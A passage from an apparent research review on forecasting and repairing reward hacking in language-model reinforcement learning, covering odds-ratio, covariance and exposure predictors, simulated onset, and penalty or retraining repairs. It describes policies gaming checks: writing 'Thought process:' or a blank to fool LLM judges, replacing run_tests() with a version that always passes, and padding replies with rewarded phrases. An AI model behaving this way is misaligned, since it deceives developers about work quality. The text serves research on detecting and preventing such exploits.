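| 1.0 | 0.95 | 262 | 0.87 | 70 |

The format runs used VerInstruct and the lexical runs used HealthBench. If the proposal is right, the bias with the higher odds ratio should have the earlier onset. This was true at a bonus size of 0.5 but not at 0.3 or 1.0, although Wang and colleagues state that the relationship holds at every size. When they calculated the ratio from the first 30 steps instead of the first 60, the format bias had the higher ratio at all three sizes, but its onset was always much later than that of the lexical bias.

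The odds ratio might fail partly because it leaves out how common the feature is. If only 2 of the 400 successful responses and 6 of the 600 unsuccessful ones contained self-praise, the ratio would still be about 0.50, but the policy would have far fewer examples to learn from. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, plus the bonus of 0.5 for self-praise. The covariance between self-praise and reward is then about 0.025 in the original example and 0.003 in the rarer one. Both are positive, so self-praise should spread in either case, but about nine times more slowly at first when it is rare.

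Wang and colleagues suspect that rarity explains why the policy did not exploit the bias in the two remaining settings. Blessing phrases are unusual in answers to VerInstruct's prompts, and rigid formats are unusual in medical advice. They give no odds ratio for either setting, although these cases would have best tested whether the ratio can distinguish exploited biases from unexploited ones.

The reported odds ratios come from the first 60 training steps, so they provide an early warning rather than a forecast made before training. A warning at step 60 leaves 418 steps to prevent self-praise, which appears at step 478, but only 8 steps before the tone bias appears at step 68. In principle, one could calculate the ratio before training just by sampling and scoring the starting policy's responses.

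*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers and judges, lists CHERRL among the results that rest on a single random seed or a single pairing of policy and judge. With one run per setting, some of the difference between nearby onsets, such as 68 and 91, could be chance.

### Whether the policy can produce the pattern on request

Before any training, one can also measure how often a model produces each feature when told to. Wang and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to include each feature and had the biased judge check 300 responses per bias. The model succeeded 100% of the time for lexical features, 98.67% for tone, 95% for self-praise and 66% for format.

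They use these rates to explain how quickly an exploit spreads after onset, not when it starts. In the lexical run on HealthBench, the feature went from 20% to 60% of responses in 18 steps. In the format run on VerInstruct, it took 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, and changing the bonus made almost no difference. This fits the idea that the policy had trouble producing the format, but this was the only format run that was exploited, so something else particular to that run could explain the slow spread equally well.

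The rate at which the model produces a feature on request doesn't predict when that feature appears unprompted. The model could produce self-praise almost whenever asked, yet self-praise appeared last on both datasets. It produced blessing phrases on request even more reliably, but they never spread on VerInstruct.

### Fifty-one trigger phrases

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on many more runs in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. Their critic was a program that checks answers to arithmetic problems, not a learned model, and they altered the program to accept any response containing a chosen phrase.

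The first planted biases used single words as triggers. Qwen3-1.7B got 85.6% of test problems right after training with the unaltered checker, 64.3% with "Certainly" as the trigger, and 0.6% with "python". The policy could put "Certainly" in front of an ordinary solution, but "python" led it to write code and invent the output.

Egashira and colleagues concluded that the outcome might depend on the behavior that comes with a word. They collected 9,216 responses from another model, OLMo3-7B, before training. For each three-word phrase, they measured how often it appeared and its *conditional advantage*, which is positive if responses containing the phrase are right more often than others to the same question. They then trained a separate policy for each of 51 phrases. Four examples illustrate the pattern:

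| Trigger phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Phrases that went with right answers tended to spread whether they were common or rare at the start. Accuracy then leveled off too low, because wrong answers with the phrase earned full reward. Phrases that went with wrong answers did the most damage, taking over and ruining the policy if they were common at the start. Rare ones died out and did no harm. A link with right answers therefore helps an exploit spread, as Wang and colleagues proposed, but a common enough exploit can spread without one.

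The covariance formula wrongly predicts that the phrase "let me verify" would at first become more common, because every response containing it earned full reward, while most others were wrong and earned nothing. The prediction probably failed because right answers without the phrase also earned full reward. The updates that made right answers more likely could also have made a phrase associated with wrong ones less likely, and once most answers were right, the phrase no longer brought any advantage.

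These measurements preceded training, but Egashira and colleagues don't report a prediction for each phrase. Each phrase also appeared in 5% to 15% of responses at the start, so the results provide little evidence about exploits that the starting policy almost never produces.

### Judges that accept empty answers

Some exploits of LLM judges are much cruder than self-praise. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy trained against Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which judged each answer against a reference answer. The policy stopped solving problems and wrote only generic openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", because the judge marked them as correct. In *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025), several training runs collapsed in a similar way, mostly to empty answers.

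Testing the judge beforehand would have revealed the weakness, and such a test requires no policy or training. Zhao and colleagues later gave a range of judges ten answers that contained no solution. On a dataset of questions from many subjects, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted "Thought process:" 67% of the time and a single blank space 50% of the time. GPT-4o accepted them 29% and 9% of the time, and Claude 4 almost never accepted either.

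But knowing what a judge accepts is not enough to predict what a policy will write. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combined the judge's acceptance rate for a pattern with the rate at which the starting policy produces it. Each training step in their experiments used 256 responses, so they calculated a pattern's *exposure* as

256 · (share of responses with the pattern) · (judge's acceptance rate).

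Exposure is the number of times per step that the judge initially rewards a pattern. A pattern that appears in 2% of responses and that the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3.1.

Their policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never produced such answers by itself, with only 19 of 174,760 responses matching any of the 14 patterns. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it on data in which each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They rotated these shares between seeds so that a pattern's frequency did not depend on how readily judges accepted it. They recorded every exposure before reinforcement learning.

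The policy exploited the judge in 12 of 36 runs. The pattern with the highest exposure was the first to take hold in all 12. The pattern with the highest acceptance rate was first in 6, and the one the policy produced most often was first in 2.

Six further runs tested the method more strictly. Each used only two patterns, chosen so that the one with higher exposure had either the lower acceptance rate or the lower frequency. Before training, Lyu and colleagues recorded their predictions of which pattern would win and the range of steps in which onset would fall. Both predictions were right in all six runs, although onset came somewhat early, at 62% to 73% of the central estimate.

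Exposure is close to the covariance predictor when a pattern is rare and the average reward is low. A rare pattern's covariance with the reward is roughly its frequency times the difference between its acceptance rate and the average reward. On hard problems the average reward is low, so this is nearly the same as exposure. On easy problems most answers earn a reward, so a pattern that the judge accepts 60% of the time may do worse than an honest attempt. The policy exploited the judges only on hard problems, even though some patterns had high exposure on easy ones.

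GRPO strengthens this effect because it divides by the spread of scores within a group. If the judge accepts only one response in a group of eight, that response gets an advantage of about 2.5. If it accepts six, each accepted response gets about 0.5.

The forecast covers only the first exploit. In four of the six two-pattern runs, the pattern exploited first had the lower acceptance rate, and in three of those four the other pattern had replaced it by step 300. Once the first exploit fills most responses, the average reward rises to that exploit's acceptance rate, and only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can become more common. The experiment also doesn't show how well exposure predicts the exploitation of patterns that a policy discovers during training, because no exploit appeared within 300 steps without seeding.

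CHERRL gave every bias the same bonus, so if the exposure idea is right, a feature's initial frequency should matter a great deal. A simple test would be to count how often each feature appears in Qwen3-4B's responses before training.

### Simulating the onset

*SimHack* simulates training to predict when an exploit will take over. Its critic is a code-testing program with known loopholes rather than a learned judge. In the main experiments, the prompt mentions that a function, run_tests(), will evaluate the solution but doesn't show the function. The policy can get full reward by writing its own version that always passes. The exploit's onset is the first step at which at least half of the responses use the loophole.

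For each coding problem, the simulator stores the probabilities that the policy will solve it, exploit the loophole or do neither. It then repeats two steps:

1. Draw simulated responses from these probabilities.
2. Update the probabilities for every problem, including those not in the current batch, according to which responses earned a reward.

The update rule comes from fitting the simulator to real training runs. In the main test, the simulator used a rule fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model to predict onsets for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight training setups. The setups differed in learning rate, order of problems and number of responses per problem. The only data from the larger model were responses it generated before training.

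The simulator's predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average, and their rank correlation with the real medians across setups was 0.85. Using five real runs of each setup to predict the median of five others gave an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, because onsets varied widely between runs. One setup had zero error with both methods, presumably because its runs never reached the onset and the last step was used instead. Without that setup, the simulator's average error is 12.9%. The full dataset contains 325 runs.

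The initial rate of exploitation did not reliably predict onset, since a policy that exploited the loophole more often at the start could take longer to reach 50%. This seems to conflict with Lyu and colleagues, who found a rank correlation of −0.84 between exposure and onset. But they kept the training settings fixed and mostly compared patterns within the same few starting policies, whereas *SimHack* compares different policies and setups. The order of the problems had a large effect, with four orders chosen using the simulator delaying the real onset by 97% on average, relative to four standard ones.

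Policies began exploiting the judge earlier when training started with easy problems than under many of the other orders. *SimHack* suggests that this order leaves the hard problems for later, when few correct solutions compete with the exploit. That fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that policies exploited judges only on hard problems.

The reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with 49 for one run of the larger model, so the method saves compute only when developers compare several setups. Because it needs a detector for the exploit and reference runs in which the exploit spreads, it can predict when a known exploit will take over, but not which unknown one a policy will find.

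## What happens to the forecast when the critic is repaired

A developer who can predict an exploit will usually try to prevent it by changing the critic. The generator may then improve, or it may exploit another weakness, which the developer would also want to predict. In image generation, a spectral discriminator corrected the texture of StyleGAN2's dogs but made the backgrounds worse. For language models, researchers have tried penalizing one feature, retraining the reward model, editing its internals and adding new penalties as training goes on.

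### A length penalty that reduced accuracy

*Reward Bias Substitution*, published in May 2026, tested the simplest repair for a preference for long responses. Its researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a policy with 3 billion parameters, against Skywork-Reward-V2, a public reward model with 8 billion. They subtracted a length penalty from the score r, so that the policy maximized

r − λ · (number of tokens) / 100.

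They trained for 600 steps with λ at 0, 4 and 8, using four random seeds per value. Raising λ from 0 to 8 shortened the average response from 204 tokens to 170, as intended, and did not change accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. A developer who checked only these two figures would have concluded that the repair had worked.

But on TriviaQA, where the policy has to write the answer itself, accuracy fell from 56% to 41%, while the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its confidence also became a worse guide to whether an answer was right, as the chance that a right answer came with more confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. Training without the penalty left all three measures where they started, so the penalty caused the changes.

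The researchers' interpretation, that the policy had switched to exploiting a preference for confidence, is less clear. Reward models tend to score hedged answers lower, but hedges also make answers longer, so a length penalty would discourage them even if the reward model scored hedged and confident answers equally. Training on the length penalty alone would help separate the two explanations. The rise in confidence was also small compared with the loss of accuracy.

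The covariance predictor might have forecast these side effects. The repair changes the reward by exactly −λ/100 per token, so the predicted shift in any other feature is proportional to −λ/100 times that feature's covariance with length. Calculating this requires only the policy's responses. If the shorter responses to a prompt are also more confident and less accurate, the penalty should make the policy more confident and less accurate. The researchers do not report this calculation. It might not have predicted the loss on TriviaQA, because the policy trained on other prompts and the formula does not cover how changes carry over to new ones.

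Basing this forecast on other models' responses can be misleading. The researchers also examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit users who had described a conflict and been judged at fault by other users. Responses that sided with the poster were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after controlling for model and prompt. This suggests that a length penalty should increase sycophancy, but sycophancy did not change significantly in the training runs.

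### Six outcomes of a repair

*Reward Bias Substitution* classifies repairs by comparing a policy trained against the original reward model with one trained against the repaired version. It compares them on true quality and on every *spurious* feature (one that adds no quality by itself) other than the one the repair targets.

| True quality | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changed |
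|---|---|---|
| Better | Successful repair | Contaminated success |
| Same | No real effect | Neutral substitution |
| Worse | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The length penalty falls in the bottom right cell if quality is measured by accuracy on TriviaQA. Overcorrection can happen because the repair is too strong, in which case a weaker version might help. It can also happen because the targeted feature was partly useful, as length can be.

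The definition of "substitution" here includes decreases as well as increases. If a length penalty also reduced flattery and left quality the same, the result would count as neutral substitution in the table, although most developers would welcome it.

### Why a fixed audit cannot tell them apart

Developers usually check a repaired reward model on an *audit set*, a fixed collection of responses written by other models or people. The main theorem in *Reward Bias Substitution* is that no score computed from such a set can reliably distinguish a successful repair from contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection. This holds even if the set includes the true quality of every response.

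A small example shows why. Suppose that responses differ in length, confidence and quality, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The reward model's score is length + confidence + quality, and the repair removes length. In each starting policy, the features follow a normal distribution and confidence is unrelated to quality. For normal distributions and a reward of this form, the covariance formula is exact, so the repair changes the mean of each feature by

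−Cov(feature, length) / β.

With β = 1, four starting policies give four different outcomes:

| Covariance of length with confidence | Covariance of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Successful repair |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

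The four rows differ only in the starting policy. They use the same reward model, repair and audit set, and the audit set contains no responses from any of the starting policies. Every audit score is therefore the same in all four rows, including any score that uses true quality.

Despite this argument, measuring in advance can work if the audit responses come from the starting policy. Those responses differ between the rows, and in this example their covariances predict every outcome exactly. The theorem is therefore a reason to measure the generator's own outputs.

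Audits that only check rankings also miss changes in the scale of the scores. Doubling every score leaves all rankings the same but has the same effect on the policy as halving β, the strength of the KL penalty. Repairs often change the spread of the scores. In one example from the paper, removing a feature increases the variance of the scores from 1.25 to 2, because that feature had been partly canceling the others.

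The choice of audit set can also change the repair, since many methods use the set to estimate how much of the score to remove. The researchers simulated a reward model whose preference for a feature grows as the feature increases. When they estimated the correction from responses with an average amount of the feature, the repair reduced quality. When they used responses with 1.5 standard deviations less of the feature, the estimated preference changed sign and the repair improved quality.

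### What measuring the optimized policy adds

A second, positive theorem shows that developers can always assign the repair to the right class if they measure true quality and all the spurious features in the outputs of both optimized policies. This is nearly true by definition, because those measurements define the classes. The theorem also assumes a complete list of spurious features and access to true quality. Because the measurements come after optimization, developers can use them to test the repair but not to forecast its effect.

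*Reward Bias Substitution* recommends optimizing against the repaired reward model with best-of-N selection or a short training run, starting from at least two unrelated policies. It also recommends reporting the resulting changes in at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Even a good result would show only that none of the measured features had replaced the original bias.

The researchers applied part of this advice to a published repair that fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it. They tested the repair on five reward models. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled all the prompts. But among responses to the same prompt, four of the models now favored shorter ones, and in three of these the correlation was stronger than before the repair. Best-of-N selection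 compares responses to the same prompt, so the pooled figure was misleading. After the repair, the selected responses did worse against a standard opponent with two of the models and better with two others.

They also surveyed 30 published repairs and found none with enough evidence to count as successful by their definition. True quality fell in at least one setting for five of the repairs, although for two of these the evidence comes from the researchers' own tests. Another 12 had improved the optimized policy, but their developers had not measured a stated list of other spurious features. The developers of the remaining 13 had not measured how quality changed in an optimized policy. None of the 30 repairs came with a measurement of the policy's confidence. Many of these repairs may have worked well, but the published results cannot rule out substitution.

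### Retraining on the exploits that a policy found

Penalizing one feature leaves the rest of the reward model unchanged. A more thorough repair would be to collect everything a policy exploits and retrain the reward model on it. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues tried this in October 2026 in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, after building Dynalize, a method that finds exploits during training.

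They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for 200 steps on two tasks, replying to patients as a counselor and writing short stories. The counseling reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' preferences, and the story reward model on people's preferences between stories. When the policies were trained against these reward models alone, the reward kept rising while scores on separate benchmarks rose and then fell. The share of counseling replies that began with "Okay" went from almost none to about 60%. By the end, almost all the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

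"Okay" would have been hard to forecast from the starting policy. As with "goblin", someone would have had to suspect the word before testing it, and the word was so rare that its covariance with the reward would have been close to zero.

Dynalize adds penalties as exploits appear:

1. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses, with their scores, and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favor.
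2. It describes at most one new habit in words, such as asking several questions at once.
3. A smaller model checks every later response for all the habits on the list, and each one it finds costs the response 0.5 points.
4. A penalty leaves the list once none of the sampled responses trigger it.

| Task | Training reward | Best benchmark score | Score at step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counseling (scale of 1 to 6) | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 |
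| Counseling | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories (scale of 0 to 100) | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The penalties improved both the best and the final scores, so they did more than stop the decline. The model that proposed the penalties also judged both benchmarks, which could have favored Dynalize. But two other judges who rated the same counseling conversations found an advantage for Dynalize that was at least as large.

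For the retraining experiment, Baldo and colleagues used the 20 habits that Dynalize had found in counseling. They paired high-scoring replies that had none of these habits with replies to the same prompt that had at least one. This gave about 15,000 new pairs, which they added to the original 30,000. The new reward model agreed with human preferences on 78.6% of test pairs, compared with 78.5% for the old one, so this test barely distinguished the two models.

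The benchmark scores of a policy trained against the new reward model again rose and then fell while the reward kept increasing. Dynalize found 15 habits in a run with the new model, and Baldo and colleagues describe them as mostly different from the first 20. But at least six look very similar to earlier ones, including asking several questions at once and restating the patient's words before asking a question. Retraining therefore seems to have left some of the reward model's old preferences in place, so not every exploit in the new run was a substitute for an old one.

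The habit of replying with just "Night." or "Talk soon." does look new. Many of the original 20 habits made replies longer, so the rejected replies in the new pairs were probably longer than the preferred ones. The reward model may have learned to favor very short replies as a result. If so, someone could have predicted the direction of the new exploit by comparing reply lengths in the new pairs, or by checking how the retrained reward model's scores varied with length.

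It is hard to say how much of the change in habits came from retraining, because even two runs with the same reward model might produce different lists. The closest comparison is a run with the original reward model in which the policy held conversations of up to four replies with a simulated patient. The 13 habits from that run only partly matched the first 20.

### Editing several preferences at once

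If repairing one preference lets another take its place, repairing several together might work better. Two methods from 2026 do this without retraining the reward model, and in the reported results both mostly produced better policies.

*BiasReducer* covers seven features, including length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy. A reward model turns each response into a long list of numbers h, and its last layer computes the score as w·h plus a constant, where w is a fixed list of weights. For each feature, the method finds a direction C in which h tends to move when the feature increases, then replaces w with

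w − λ · (w·C / C·C) · C.

With λ = 1, the score no longer changes along C, and a larger λ reverses the original preference. The method sets λ separately for each feature, lets accuracy on ordinary preference data fall by at most two percentage points, and combines up to four edits.

Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct were each trained with GRPO, once against the original reward model and once against an edited version. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged 100 responses from each policy. With the edited reward model, Qwen3-4B's average quality rose from 4.29 to 4.53 out of 10, and its share of needlessly wordy responses fell from 74% to 58%. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's quality barely changed, from 4.02 to 4.01, while its share of wordy responses fell from 70% to 55%. Sycophancy also fell in both policies.

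These results are evidence that a repair doesn't always lead to another exploit. But the developers also asked the judge about unsupported confidence, and the published results don't include it. This is the most important omission, because confidence is what rose under the length penalty.

The tests of the reward models themselves are less informative. Accuracy rose by 18 percentage points on the benchmark of real votes mentioned earlier, but people in that benchmark always preferred the shorter response, so a reward model that always chose the shorter response would get a perfect score. For one reward model on this benchmark, the method chose a λ of 1.5 for length, which more than removes the preference. Such an overcorrection would raise the benchmark score, although the stable quality of the trained policies suggests that any overcorrection in their training was not severe.

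In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) edited the reward model's internal units instead. They looked for units whose activity followed one of five features: length, number of paragraphs, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. They fixed each of these units, less than 2% of the total, at its median value so that it no longer responded to the text.

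Two reward models, each with and without the edits, labeled pairs of responses, and two policies were trained on those labels. In all four combinations of reward model and policy, editing raised the policy's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval. On MT-Bench, which tests longer conversations, scores rose in two combinations and fell slightly in the other two. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, scores rose in three.

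Unlike most developers of repairs, Shinoda and colleagues also counted all five features in the responses of one policy, Gemma-2-9B, after training. With one reward model, two repairs that corrected only for length raised the average number of exclamation marks per response from 0.50 to 0.66 and 0.62, a small but direct case of substitution. This substitution did not happen with the other reward model, or when they edited all five preferences together.

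The combined edit also had a much weaker effect than a simple length penalty. With the first reward model, it shortened the policy's responses by less than 2%, while the penalty shortened them by 22%. The policies may have substituted few other exploits because the edit repaired so little. They also trained only once on a fixed set of labeled responses, which gave them less opportunity to find new exploits than continued training against a reward model would.

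### Measuring again as the generator changes

Repairing a critic can make earlier measurements of its blind spots wrong, and they become more outdated as the generator's outputs change. For example, Wang and colleagues forecast how quality would change after edits to a reward model, but by the end of training the forecasts were wrong about the direction of the change. A developer therefore needs to measure the repaired critic on the generator's current outputs and repeat the measurement as training continues.

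*BiasReducer* chooses which preferences to edit partly by how strongly each feature covaries with the reward in a new set of responses. Measuring this doesn't have to take many samples. With 100 pairs of responses from each part of a benchmark, it picked the same top feature as with the full set 89% of the time. With 200 pairs, it did so 97% of the time. The best feature to edit differed between benchmarks, so measurements from one set of responses could not simply replace those from another.

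Dynalize already repeats its inspection every five steps, but Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that it can't stop an exploit before the policy shows it. "Okay" spread just as quickly with Dynalize as without it until a penalty explicitly covered the word. The method accepts a new habit only if it finds examples in responses to at least two prompts. A habit that appears in 1% of responses would meet this condition in only about 4% of samples of 32 responses, compared with 84% for a habit that appears in 10%.

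Tracking the covariance between the reward and features that someone has already listed could give an earlier warning, and it would add almost no computation. Each training step in these runs produced 512 scored responses, so a habit found in 1% of responses would appear about five times per step.
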